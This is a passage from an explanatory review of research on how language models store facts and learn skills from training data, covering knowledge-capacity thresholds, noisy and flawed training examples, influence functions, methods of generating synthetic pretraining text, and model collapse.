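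In a run of fixed length, a larger share of biographies also means more exposures to each one, and the extra exposures might have been the real cause. Gu and colleagues tested this by training the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long at a share of 20%. Accuracy remained near zero, even though each biography appeared about 3,000 times, three times as often as Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed to reach full capacity. The same test on the larger model reached only about 200 exposures, so it is less conclusive.

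They measured how much training the small model needed to reach a given accuracy. As the share fell from 80% to 40%, the training needed rose in inverse proportion, as expected if only the number of exposures mattered. Below 40%, it rose much faster. At 25%, the model needed more than twice as much training as even an exponential curve predicted.

Their explanation is that a model has limited room and fills it with whatever lowers the average loss most. Suppose that one fact accounts for a fraction f of everything the model has to predict. Storing one more bit of that fact lowers the average loss by f. The same bit could instead hold some regularity of web text. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A/M^α, the familiar shape of a scaling law, then one more bit there is worth about

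αA / M^(α+1)

As long as the value of storing another bit of web text is larger than the fact's frequency f, the model does best to use all its capacity for web text and none for the fact. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so another bit of it is worth less, and rarer facts become worth storing. The minimum frequency for a fact to be stored is therefore proportional to 1/M^(α+1). The invented people all appear equally often, so their facts all reach this minimum at the same model size, and the score jumps there.

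Gu and colleagues tested the theory's prediction by mixing 10,000 biographies into the training data at very different rates. For each model size, they noted how rare a biography could be before accuracy fell below 80%. The exponent relating this threshold to model size was 1.15, reasonably close to the 1.28 they predicted from the loss on web text. The measured exponent means that a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

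This theory and the junk experiment each explain something the other does not. A model that made the best use of its capacity would have ignored the varied junk, because each junk person appeared much less often than each useful one. The theory describes only models that have finished learning, so it cannot explain the slowdown that the junk caused. A developer may face either problem. More exposures help a model that is learning slowly, but a model below the threshold needs more parameters or data in which the facts make up a larger share.

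The thresholds apply to skills as well as knowledge. In one test, Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Models learned this procedure only when the examples made up a large enough share of the data or the model was large enough. A developer who tests a small amount of new data on a small model may therefore see no effect and wrongly discard data that would have helped a larger one.

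### Raising the frequency of each fact

Giving the biographies a larger share of the training data makes the model worse at general tasks. At a share of 30%, the 410-million-parameter model had lost about 2 percentage points on these tasks, the most Gu and colleagues would accept, and had still learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. They looked for ways to make each fact appear more often without increasing the share.

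The first was to delete biographies at random. Keeping a quarter of them raised the model's accuracy over the full set from near zero to 23.5%, which means that it had learned almost everyone who was left. Keeping 56% raised accuracy to 39.8%. Keeping 62.5% made each person too rare again, and accuracy fell back to almost nothing. Deleting data helps only below the threshold, and the model never learns the deleted facts, so a developer would want to choose them more carefully than at random.

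The second remedy was to restate the facts briefly. The researchers continued training an existing 410-million-parameter model on data that included real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, with ten paraphrases of each. They added lines that gave only a person's name, birth date and occupation, while keeping biographical text at 10% of the training data. When the added lines were a tenth as long as the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts. At three tenths, it learned 20 times as many. Deleting half of the biographies instead of adding these lines gave a fourfold gain.

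Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, also found that models recalled fewer facts than they had room for whenever the training data contained more information than the model could hold. The shortfall grew when some facts appeared more often than others. They used the training loss to choose which data to drop, aiming to leave fewer facts with more even frequencies. On Wikipedia text, a 110-million-parameter model trained on the selected data memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as a model of the same size trained on everything, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full data.

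### How far invented biographies can stand for real text

Invented people are useful because the experimenter knows exactly what the model has read about them and how many bits of information that contains. This also makes them unlike most real facts, because a real person's employer, city and profession are related, so a model can guess some of them from the others. Li notes that a founding year still takes around 9 bits, even though a model can estimate it roughly from context. The capacity figures should be most reliable for obscure facts about particular people and places, which are the closest real counterpart to the biographies.

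Results from real models are consistent with the experiments. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, Li found that accuracy on obscure facts rises steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) relates recall to model size and to how much a topic appears in training data, covering topics from common ones such as climate change to rare ones such as preventing school dropout in rural areas. As models get smaller, recall fails first on rare topics. By the paper's formula, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic, so adding data on that topic looks far more practical than adding parameters. The study is observational and compares finished models that differ in many other ways.

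Gu and colleagues tested their threshold on three families of open models with questions from PopQA, using monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each subject appears in training data. Larger models in each family could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the trend roughly followed the kind of curve they predicted. They don't expect a sudden jump in knowledge of a whole encyclopedia, because its facts differ in frequency and difficulty and each would cross its own threshold at a different point. The overall score would rise gradually even if every fact behaved as the theory predicts.

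Counting exposures is also less precise with real text. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes experiments that added or removed pretraining documents relevant to particular facts. Adding documents generally helped the model learn a fact and removing them generally hindered it, but the model failed to learn some facts even with the additions and still knew others after the removals. This may be partly because documents state facts in many ways, some of which a search for relevant pages will miss.

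The harmful "junk" consisted of random facts that were rarely repeated and had exactly the same format as the useful ones. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to web pages full of things like product serial numbers. Mathematics exercises follow rules, so there is no reason to expect them to reduce a model's capacity for facts by 95%.

Learning rules may still use some of a model's capacity. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) trained small models on random facts and on facts that follow from rules, such as who someone's grandmother is, given each person's parents. Every training set included all the random facts, but the number of rule-based facts varied. The study counted how many false statements a model rated at least as likely as the true statement it was least sure of. Small and medium-sized models generally made the fewest such errors with an intermediate share of rule-based facts, while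 larger models were less affected by the share. When the share was fixed, models made more errors if they had more rules to learn. The models were tiny and the statements were only three tokens long, but the result suggests that teaching a skill is most likely to reduce what a model knows when the model is small for what it has to learn.

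## Why flawed or fictional data can still teach skill

To learn someone's birthday, a model needs enough exposures to that particular birthday. A skill is different, because every example of it exercises the same steps. Suppose that a tenth of the answers are wrong in a file of a thousand multiplication exercises, and a tenth of the dates are wrong in a list of a thousand birthdays. A model that trains on the list may learn a hundred wrong birthdays, since nothing else in the list contradicts them. A model that trains on the exercises sees nine hundred correct examples of one rule, while the wrong answers follow no rule at all. Multiplying correctly is still the best way to predict the next answer. (A birthday gets similar protection if it appears on ten pages and nine of them agree, but obscure facts seldom appear that often.)

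Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, measured how much error in its training data a model can tolerate. They fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on 20,000 arithmetic problems with the working written out, and randomly changed digits in the working and the answers but never in the questions. The model learned to add numbers of up to ten digits perfectly even when 70% of the digits in every example were corrupt, but it learned nothing when 90% were.

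The frequency of the right digit may explain why the limit lies there. If a corrupted digit is equally likely to become any of the nine others, the right digit still appears 30% of the time at 70% corruption, and each wrong one appears about 8% of the time. At 90%, all ten digits are equally common, so nothing in the text indicates which is right.

This can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on answers without written steps did much worse. Their accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the share of corrupted examples rose, and the number of wrong digits in each example made little difference. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that written steps help because the model can look back at several of them instead of depending on a single one.

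### Tracing answers back to training documents

If a model learns procedures from many examples but facts from a few particular pages, its answers to procedural and factual questions should depend on different training documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this difference in two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

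The direct way to find out how much a document contributed to an answer would be to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer's probability changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the result with influence functions. The influence of a document x on an answer is roughly

I(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

where f is the log-probability of the answer and L(x) is the loss on the document. The gradient ∇L(x) shows how training on the document would move the parameters, and ∇f shows which movements would make the answer more likely. H describes how sharply the overall training loss curves around the current parameters, which determines how far one document can shift them. A positive score means that the document made the answer more likely.

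Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million pieces of pretraining text, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The factual questions were about things such as the height of the tallest mountain and the year a particular library opened. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

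For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower factual figure. Missing answers don't fully explain the low reasoning figures. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample that stated the result of one of the steps, but none of these ranked in the top 500.

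The documents that ranked highly for reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. For slope questions, they included a multiple-choice exercise giving the formula and a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line. Documents like these appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. Most factual questions had no such overlap, and neither did most of the control questions, which resembled the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. However, some of the overlap seemed to come from the way documents laid out their steps.

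The sources differed too. Wikipedia and trivia were prominent for factual questions. For reasoning, pages from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange appeared near the top about ten times as often as they would by chance, and other sources of code about twice as often.

The main weakness is that the sample covers only a small part of the pretraining text, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it that contained answers to the reasoning questions. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, since the documents they found were plainly relevant and had similar effects across questions. The mathematics was also very easy, so the results may not extend to harder reasoning. But they suggest that a developer who wants a model to calculate slopes needs text that demonstrates the method, rather than text with every possible pair of points.

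### Training on solutions with wrong answers

Developers who generate worked solutions usually discard those that end in a wrong answer. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained models on such solutions. They had Gemma 2, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, write 64 solutions to each problem in a set. They then fine-tuned smaller models on one of three datasets: human-written solutions, generated solutions with right answers, or generated solutions with wrong answers.

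Besides GSM8K, MATH and the programming test MBPP, they used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The table gives the best accuracy in each case. The first column of scores is for the original model with four worked examples in its prompt.

| Test and model | Original model | Human solutions | Wrong answers only | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
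| GSM8K, Gemma 2B | 25% | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 39% | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MATH, Gemma 2B | 17% | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH, Llama 8B | 19% | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| Countdown, Gemma 2B | 6% | none available | 16% | 36% |
| Countdown, Llama 8B | 16% | none available | 21% | 38% |
| Countdown, Qwen 1.5B | 9% | none available | 18% | 34% |
| MBPP, Gemma 2B | not reported | 22% | 26% | 29% |
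| MBPP, Llama 8B | not reported | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MBPP, Qwen 1.5B | not reported | 28% | 45% | 47% |

The most striking gains are on GSM8K, where only 594 wrong solutions raised Llama's score by 20 points. The MATH gains are much less certain, because they amount to 10 or 20 problems out of 500 and choosing the best result from each set of runs inflates the scores. On average, Llama scored slightly lower on MATH with wrong solutions than with human ones. Qwen, which already solved 53% of MATH and 69% of GSM8K, gained nothing on either test. On Countdown, right answers were far more useful than wrong ones.

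Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that generated solutions read more like what the small model would write, so they are easier for it to learn from. At the start of training, Gemma 2B had a loss of 0.86 on the human solutions to MATH problems and about 0.58 on the generated ones. To test this, the researchers had the 27-billion-parameter model reword the human solutions without changing the mathematics. The rewording raised Gemma 2B's accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20%, and that of a 9-billion-parameter version from 30% to 37%, higher than with any other collection.

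The second explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer can still be mostly right. One problem asks how many programmes of four courses a student can choose from six, if the programme must include English and at least one of two mathematics courses. A rejected solution divided the problem into the correct three cases but counted 6 programmes instead of 3 in each of two cases, and so reached 15 instead of 9. It is still a better example to learn from than an accepted solution that reached 9 by luck after counting the same case three times.

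The researchers examined ten solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers from the 27-billion-parameter model. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor faults, and four of those with right answers had faulty reasoning. These samples are tiny, but they show how a filter that checks only the final answer can discard sound methods and keep unsound ones.

### Practising on fictional people

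Wrong solutions to real problems still contain some true information. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin et al., 2026) removed that information too by training models on invented worlds. In PhantomWiki, one of the paper's four data sources, a program creates 25 people with random hobbies, jobs, friends and relatives, and writes a short article about each. It then generates questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" Answering takes several steps, each using a different article.

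The model had all 25 articles in its prompt, so it didn't need to remember facts about anyone. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers on 10,000 questions. They then tested the models on real questions, mostly drawn from Wikipedia, again with both relevant and irrelevant passages in the prompt.

Training on PhantomWiki raised the F1 scores of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, by 56% to 131% on the five real tests, relative to its original scores. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The model had plenty of room to improve, since its original F1 was 0.36 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MuSiQue, a harder test. Even reinforcement learning on arithmetic word problems raised its HotpotQA score from 0.36 to 0.48.

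None of this improvement can come from new facts, but it could come from learning how to present an answer. Kabra and colleagues tested this by rewarding models only for putting their answers between the required tags. This did little for Qwen3-0.6B, so most of its improvement must have another source. But the same reward raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on HotpotQA from 0.02 to 0.43. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 0.59 to 0.64, compared with 0.67 after reinforcement learning on arithmetic, so that model's gain in reasoning on this test may be quite small.

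Other evidence suggests that the smallest model did learn to combine information. As training went on, its written reasoning on MuSiQue contained more of the correct intermediate answers, although the reward depended only on the final answer. It also improved on fictional questions with more steps than any in its training data.

The training method mattered as well as the data. On the same arithmetic problems, supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on new problems of that kind to 77%, compared with 65% for reinforcement learning. But the fine-tuned model's HotpotQA score reached only 0.40, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score fell slightly after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning gave mixed results for models with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Limited memory forced the researchers to use less suitable settings for these models, so it is unclear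 whether larger models benefit less. Training on real questions worked better than training on fictional ones, but real questions cost more to produce.

### More parameters for facts, more examples for code

A rule that covers many cases should take less room to store than facts do, though a model may need many examples to learn it. The scaling experiments of Roberts and colleagues, described in the opening section, fit this account. Given the same amount of computation, the best model for factual questions was larger than the best one for code.

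They used nine computing budgets, the largest 500 times the smallest. They formed their hypothesis on nine of 19 datasets and checked it on the other ten, though some of the datasets were different parts of the same test. They measured the loss on the right answer instead of counting correct answers, which gives a usable signal even when a small model gets nearly everything wrong.

To test whether the data mixture alone explained the difference, the researchers varied the share of code from about 11% to more than 80%, and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%. The difference remained at equal shares, at least at the smallest budget.

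The researchers used code as a stand-in for reasoning in these experiments to avoid defining reasoning. It is an imperfect substitute because programming also takes knowledge. The gap between code and factual questions was wider when the researchers looked only at Python. They suspect that small models cannot easily compress languages that are rare in the training data, which would make those languages behave more like collections of facts.

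These results affect how a developer should choose a model's size. Loss on general web text tracked performance on factual questions, while loss on code tracked performance on programming. The choice of text for measuring loss changed the apparent best size by up to nearly 50% at the smallest compute budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. A developer who uses only code to choose the size may end up with a model too small for the facts it needs.

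### When wrong examples teach the wrong procedure

Errors do the most damage when they replace the method. Chandra and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false theorems. One problem was to find how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons. The model multiplied the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24, later divided by the cube root of 4, and concluded that the answer was 9.26 lemons instead of the correct 3.

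Researchers mixed fully flawed solutions with generated ones that had right answers and trained Gemma 2B on the result. The model's best MATH score was 23% with no flawed solutions in the data, 18% when a quarter of the data was flawed, 14% at half and 12% at three quarters. When all of the data was flawed, its best score was 8%, below the 12% the original model scored with no examples in its prompt. The flawed solutions had about the same initial loss as the good ones, so text that resembles a model's own writing can still make it worse if the steps are wrong.

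Errors that carry through the working are also more harmful than isolated ones. Havrilla and Iyer compared isolated errors, where a digit is written wrong but the next step continues from the correct value, with errors where each later step builds on the wrong value. Models tolerated very high rates of isolated errors but did poorly at much lower rates of errors that carried through. This is probably because the steps before and after an isolated error are still correct, so the model can use them to work out what should come next, whereas after an error that carries through, the rest of the solution no longer matches the question.

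An example with such an error can still be useful. The solution to the course-counting problem included its two wrong counts in the total, but it still showed how to divide the problem into cases. The most useful check when deciding which generated solutions to remove is whether the method would work if the arithmetic were right.

Missing steps can also lower accuracy. Havrilla and Iyer deleted lines of working at random from every addition example. Accuracy was lowest, at 60%, when they deleted about three quarters of the lines, and rose to 91% when they deleted all of them. They suggest that partial deletion does more harm because it gives each example a different form, so the model has no consistent procedure to imitate.

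### Junk posts and skipped reasoning

Text can also weaken reasoning without showing any wrong steps. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training four existing chat models on Twitter/X posts. Their main "junk" collection contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. A control collection contained posts of more than 100 tokens with no such responses. Each collection had about 1.2 million tokens. The models went through the data three times, then had a short round of training on following instructions.

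The largest effect was on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, it originally scored 77.2% when asked to reason step by step. It scored 72.1% after training on the control posts and 57.2% after training on the junk. So 15 of the 20 points lost were due to the difference between junk and control posts, and 5 came from further training on posts of any kind. Training on a half-and-half mixture of junk and control posts gave 69.3%. The other three models scored roughly 4 to 7 points lower with junk than with control posts.

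Several common kinds of low quality can't explain this result. The researchers selected the main junk collection without considering its content, so they did not choose it for false statements. It had fewer exact duplicates than the control collection (5% versus 14%) and an equally varied vocabulary. None of the five faults in the opening section's table describes it well.

In 84% of the failures after junk training, the model answered without reasoning first. Short posts rarely contain reasoning, so they may have taught the model to give brief answers even when a question required several steps. But length was not the only factor. When Xing and colleagues selected junk posts by length alone, the reasoning score fell 10 points relative to the control, compared with almost 17 when they selected by popularity alone. The popular posts were angrier and more negative on average, but nobody has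 shown which of their properties caused the drop.

They also made a second junk collection by having a model pick out posts with sensational claims, clickbait or little substance. Llama scored 67.7% after training on this collection, compared with 76.6% after training on better posts. Replacing a fifth of the junk with better posts removed the loss, so a small amount of useful text may be enough to preserve a skill in some cases.

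The damage from the main collection was hard to reverse. Increasing the instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000 still left Llama 17 points below its original reasoning score. Critiques from a stronger model reduced skipped reasoning to nearly its original level. But the critiques also pointed out errors of fact and logic, so the improvement doesn't establish that the original ability was still intact.

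The experiment further trained finished models on a concentrated set of posts, and its results depended on how strongly this training changed the parameters. With updates a tenth of the usual size, Llama scored 46.3% on the same questions without written reasoning after training on junk, close to its original 47.5%. With updates ten times the usual size, training on even the control posts reduced this score to 37%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the risk of further training on a narrow style than about the effect of including the same posts among trillions of tokens of varied pretraining text.

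## Choosing how synthetic text is made

A developer who generates training text can choose its facts, steps and style, whereas text collected from the web has those its writers gave it. The method of generation largely determines whether the text can teach facts as well as skills. Generating training text to order became widely known in 2023 through phi-1, a Microsoft model for writing Python programs.

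### What phi-1 showed about code

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that most public code teaches a beginner very little, because many files make no sense without other files and many only set constants or arrange buttons on a screen. The researchers had GPT-4 rate the educational value of about 100,000 samples from a collection of more than 35 billion tokens of Python files and programming questions. They trained a small classifier on those ratings and used it to select about 6 billion tokens. They also used GPT-3.5 to generate just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. A model asked for many textbooks tends to repeat the same lesson, so they varied the topics and intended readers of the textbooks and the function names in the exercises.

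Phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, went through the filtered code and textbooks about eight times and then trained on the exercises. It solved 50.6% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, compared with 33.6% for StarCoder, which is 12 times larger and trained on a trillion tokens.

The generated textbooks contributed less to this result than the paper's title suggests. In a 350-million-parameter version, filtering the code raised the score from 12.2% to 17.7%, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%. In the full-size model, training on the exercises raised the score from 29% to 50.6%. Each exercise involves completing a function from a description, as in HumanEval, so part of that increase may come from practice with the format.

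Phi-1 showed that a small model can learn to write short functions from about 7 billion tokens of clear text. But its evaluations tested coding, and Python lessons contain few arbitrary facts. The ones they do contain, such as the names of common functions, recur constantly. The results therefore don't show how well a model recalls facts when generated lessons replace encyclopedia pages in its training data. Phi-1.5, released later in 2023, extended the textbook method to common sense and general knowledge, where factual recall matters much more.

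### Where each method gets its facts

Suppose that a local history website contains this passage (the bridge and the people are invented):

The Harwick footbridge opened in May 1907 after two years of work. Ellen Tarrant, the deputy county surveyor, designed it. It is 42 metres long and cost £3,150. The parish paid £1,200 and the railway company paid the rest.

A developer could use it in any of the following ways.

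| Method | Text that a model might produce |
|---|---|
| New textbook text on the topic "footbridges" | A footbridge must carry its own weight as well as the people crossing it. Many designers use a truss, a frame of triangles, because a triangle keeps its shape unless one of its sides changes length. |
| Rephrasing | Deputy county surveyor Ellen Tarrant designed the 42-metre Harwick footbridge, which opened in May 1907 after two years' work. The parish contributed £1,200 of the £3,150 cost, and the railway company paid the balance. |
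| Conversion into questions | Who designed the Harwick footbridge? Ellen Tarrant. When did it open? In May 1907. How much did the railway company pay? £1,950. |
| Conversion into a table with a question | Length: 42 metres. Total cost: £3,150. Parish: £1,200. Railway company: £1,950. Who paid more? The railway company, by £750. |
| Conversion into a mathematics problem | A footbridge cost £3,150, and the parish paid £1,200. How much did the railway company pay? £3,150 − £1,200 = £1,950. |
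| Conversion into a tutorial | How to build a footbridge: 1. Appoint a designer. 2. Ask the parish and the railway company to share the cost. 3. Allow two years for the work. |

To produce new textbook text, the developer chooses a topic and an intended reader, and the generator writes from the information stored in its parameters, with at most a keyword taken from a web page. The lesson therefore can't include a real bridge that the generator has no information about, and if it needs an example, the generator may invent one. The generator's mistakes are also likely to be consistent, unlike random errors in an arithmetic file, which cancel out. A generator that has learned the wrong date for a treaty may repeat it in every lesson on the subject.

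To rephrase a document, the developer puts the whole text in the prompt and asks for the same content in a clearer style. Because the facts come from the document, the output can preserve rare facts that were not in the generator's training data, but it can also repeat the document's errors. The generator may drop a detail, change a figure or add something from its training, although many prompts forbid additions.

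Conversion uses the same prompt, with the document in it, but specifies a new structure. Which facts are kept depends on that structure. Questions can cover every detail, but the mathematics problem omits the bridge's name, designer and date. The tutorial turns the history of one bridge into general advice that isn't in the source. Some conversions also add a skill. Three of them include subtraction, which is absent from the original passage.

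### Rephrased and textbook-style text compared

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to compare new textbook-style text with two kinds of rewriting. One kind turned web pages into clear, polished prose, and the other turned them into questions and answers. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model generated the synthetic text for the main experiments, and the organic text was unfiltered web pages. The researchers measured loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text.

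Models trained only on rewritten pages did no better than models trained on web pages, and models trained only on textbook-style text did notably worse. Mixtures worked much better. With large token budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone.

A finer search found that the best share of polished prose was about 30% at every size tested. The best share of questions and answers fell from about 50% to about 30% as models and budgets grew. The best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% in small runs and rose in larger ones. Kang and colleagues associate textbook mixtures with worse models in their discussion, but their results are less negative. A mixture with 33% textbook-style text overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, and only the 67% mixture stayed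 behind web text alone.

They also had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages to compare them as generators. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was more useful than text from the smallest. Text from the largest was no more useful still, and its polished prose was consistently worse for training. This is plausible for rewriting, because the page supplies the facts and the generator only has to restate them accurately. The experiment didn't include textbooks written from memory, for which a larger generator's knowledge could matter a great deal.

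These results provide little evidence about how well a model recalls facts. Names, dates and figures make up a small part of ordinary text, so a model's average loss can improve while its predictions of rare facts get worse. The comparison with unfiltered web pages also overstates the benefit of rewriting, since a developer could remove some of the worst pages without generating any text.

### Testing whether the benefit is only imitation

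A small model that trains on a larger model's text may only be absorbing the larger model's knowledge. DatologyAI (2025) tested this idea in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, which introduced BeyondWeb, the company's method for rewriting web pages. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in showing that careful rewriting beats simpler alternatives.

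Its experiments used 1-billion-parameter models and 20 billion training tokens. Half of the tokens were organic, and the other half varied. The scores are averages over 14 multiple-choice tests.

| Second half of the training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same organic text again | 45.5% |
| Continuations of that text by an 8-billion-parameter model | 46.2% |
| Different organic text | 46.2% |
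| Summaries by an 8-billion-parameter model | 46.7% |
| Cosmopedia, a public collection of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories | 47.1% |
| Rephrased versions of the same organic text | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

The continuations are the best evidence against pure imitation. The model that wrote them was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could have put that knowledge into them, yet they helped no more than different organic text did. Rephrased text led to scores 3 points higher, although it came from pages already in the training data. The form of the text therefore seems to matter, as well as who wrote it.

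DatologyAI also argues that much of the benefit of textbook-style text comes from packing more information into each token, because simple summaries nearly matched Cosmopedia. This is less certain, because a capable model also wrote the summaries, and the comparison can't separate the effect of condensing a page from the effect of having a capable model rewrite it.

Better sources may explain part of BeyondWeb's lead over plain rephrasing, because in the main experiments the company made BeyondWeb from specially selected pages in another web collection. The company has not released the data, so outsiders can't easily check this. None of the 14 tests requires a model to produce a fact without being given possible answers, so they don't show whether any of these methods improved recall.

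### Gains and losses by task

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared a dozen rewriting prompts and included a recall test. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each. In the main comparison, half of the data was pages from FineWeb-HQ, a set of web pages with high scores for educational value, and the other half was pages from the same set rewritten by a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They usually compared the results with those from DCLM, a filtered web collection that gave the best average score of any existing dataset they tried.

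SQuAD tests reading comprehension, with the relevant passage in the prompt. ARC contains school science questions, and only the easier ones are used here. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four sentences most plausibly continues a description, often of an everyday scene. TriviaQA tests recall. The scores are evidently adjusted for guessing, since random choices on HellaSwag would otherwise score 25.

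| Training data | SQuAD | ARC | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM only | 42.6 | 15.3 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| FineWeb-HQ only | 34.5 | 17.3 | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| Cosmopedia only | 37.4 | 11.0 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| FineWeb-HQ and mathematics problems | 53.8 | 20.7 | 7.7 | 14.5 |
| FineWeb-HQ and lists of questions | 50.2 | 21.6 | 7.7 | 13.5 |
| FineWeb-HQ and tables | 47.4 | 22.8 | 7.4 | 15.5 |
| FineWeb-HQ and tutorials | 45.5 | 21.3 | 7.7 | 14.4 |

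Models trained on any of the four structured formats scored higher on SQuAD and ARC than models trained on DCLM, but lower on HellaSwag. With SmolLM2, a better generator for this purpose, the table format's gain on SQuAD reached 18.7 points. Niklaus and colleagues caution that such gains can come partly from training text that resembles the test. A list of questions about a passage, for example, is close to the format of SQuAD.

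Adding organic text recovered part of the loss on HellaSwag. A model trained only on tables scored 6.1, and adding FineWeb-HQ pages raised the score to 7.4, compared with 9.3 for DCLM. FineWeb-HQ alone scored 7.5, so most of the remaining gap came from the choice of organic pages. Tutorials mixed with DCLM scored 8.9, and tutorials mixed with even the pages rated lowest for educational value scored 8.8. A filter for educational value probably removes much of the everyday writing that helps with HellaSwag, and rewriting the remaining pages can't restore it.

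On TriviaQA, the model trained only on Cosmopedia, whose generator wrote from memory, scored 2.3. Models trained only on structured rewrites of web pages scored between 11.1 and 14.3, about as well as or better than the model trained on FineWeb-HQ. Cosmopedia also differs in its topics and generator, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is large, and it favours putting a real document in the prompt when the text has to teach facts.

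Practice in giving short, exact answers is a likelier explanation than added facts for much of the gain from structured rewrites. A mathematics problem about the Harwick footbridge leaves out almost everything a quiz could ask, yet mathematics problems raised the TriviaQA score from 11.6 to 14.5. Two prompts designed to preserve information, one for lists of facts and one for textbook-like passages, gave only 11.5 and 10.5. Comparing pass@k at a large k, with and without the rewrites, could help settle which explanation is right.

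The generator's size mattered little here too. Averaged over all 12 tests, a model trained on data from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 15.3, and one trained on data from the 27-billion-parameter version scored 14.8. When the model being trained had 6.2 billion parameters, the scores were 16.9 and 16.7. However, a more complicated prompt, which asks the generator to plan before rewriting, did benefit from a 4-billion-parameter generator.

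Variety in the synthetic text may have mattered more than how closely it followed the prompt. In a sample of mathematics outputs, all of Qwen 3's had a distinct problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's text were nevertheless better. In a larger sample of 10,000 outputs, 7,619 of Qwen's began with the same label, whereas SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that varied text is better than perfectly formatted text. However, the correlation across outputs was weak, and SmolLM2 had previously been trained on rewriting tasks, which could also explain its advantage.

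Rewriting can make poor pages useful. A model trained on FineWeb-HQ alone averaged 11.8, and replacing half of that text with tutorials made from pages with low educational scores raised the average to 13.0. DatologyAI found a similar benefit from rewriting ordinary web pages, but a larger one from rewriting good pages, even when the model also trained on the originals.

### What happens when models train on earlier models' output

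All these experiments involve one round of generation. Much of the worry about synthetic data concerns repeated rounds, in which each model trains on text generated by the previous model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline model collapse and divide it into two stages. In the early stage, models lose rare content. In the late stage, their output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to the original data.

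The researchers demonstrated this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They first fine-tuned the model on the articles, then gave it each block of 64 tokens from the collection and had it write the next 64. This produced an artificial collection of the same size. They trained a new copy of the model on that collection, had it write the next one, and repeated the process.

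Later generations of models trained only on generated text became worse at predicting real articles. They also produced more and more text to which the original model would have given a high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about English church towers, the first model trained on generated text placed a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the decline was minor.

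The experiment was a harsh test in one respect, because the model produced each continuation with beam search, a method that looks for high-probability sequences, so the text was bound to favour common content. Starting every generation from a model that had already trained on real text made the test milder.

### Why rare facts disappear first

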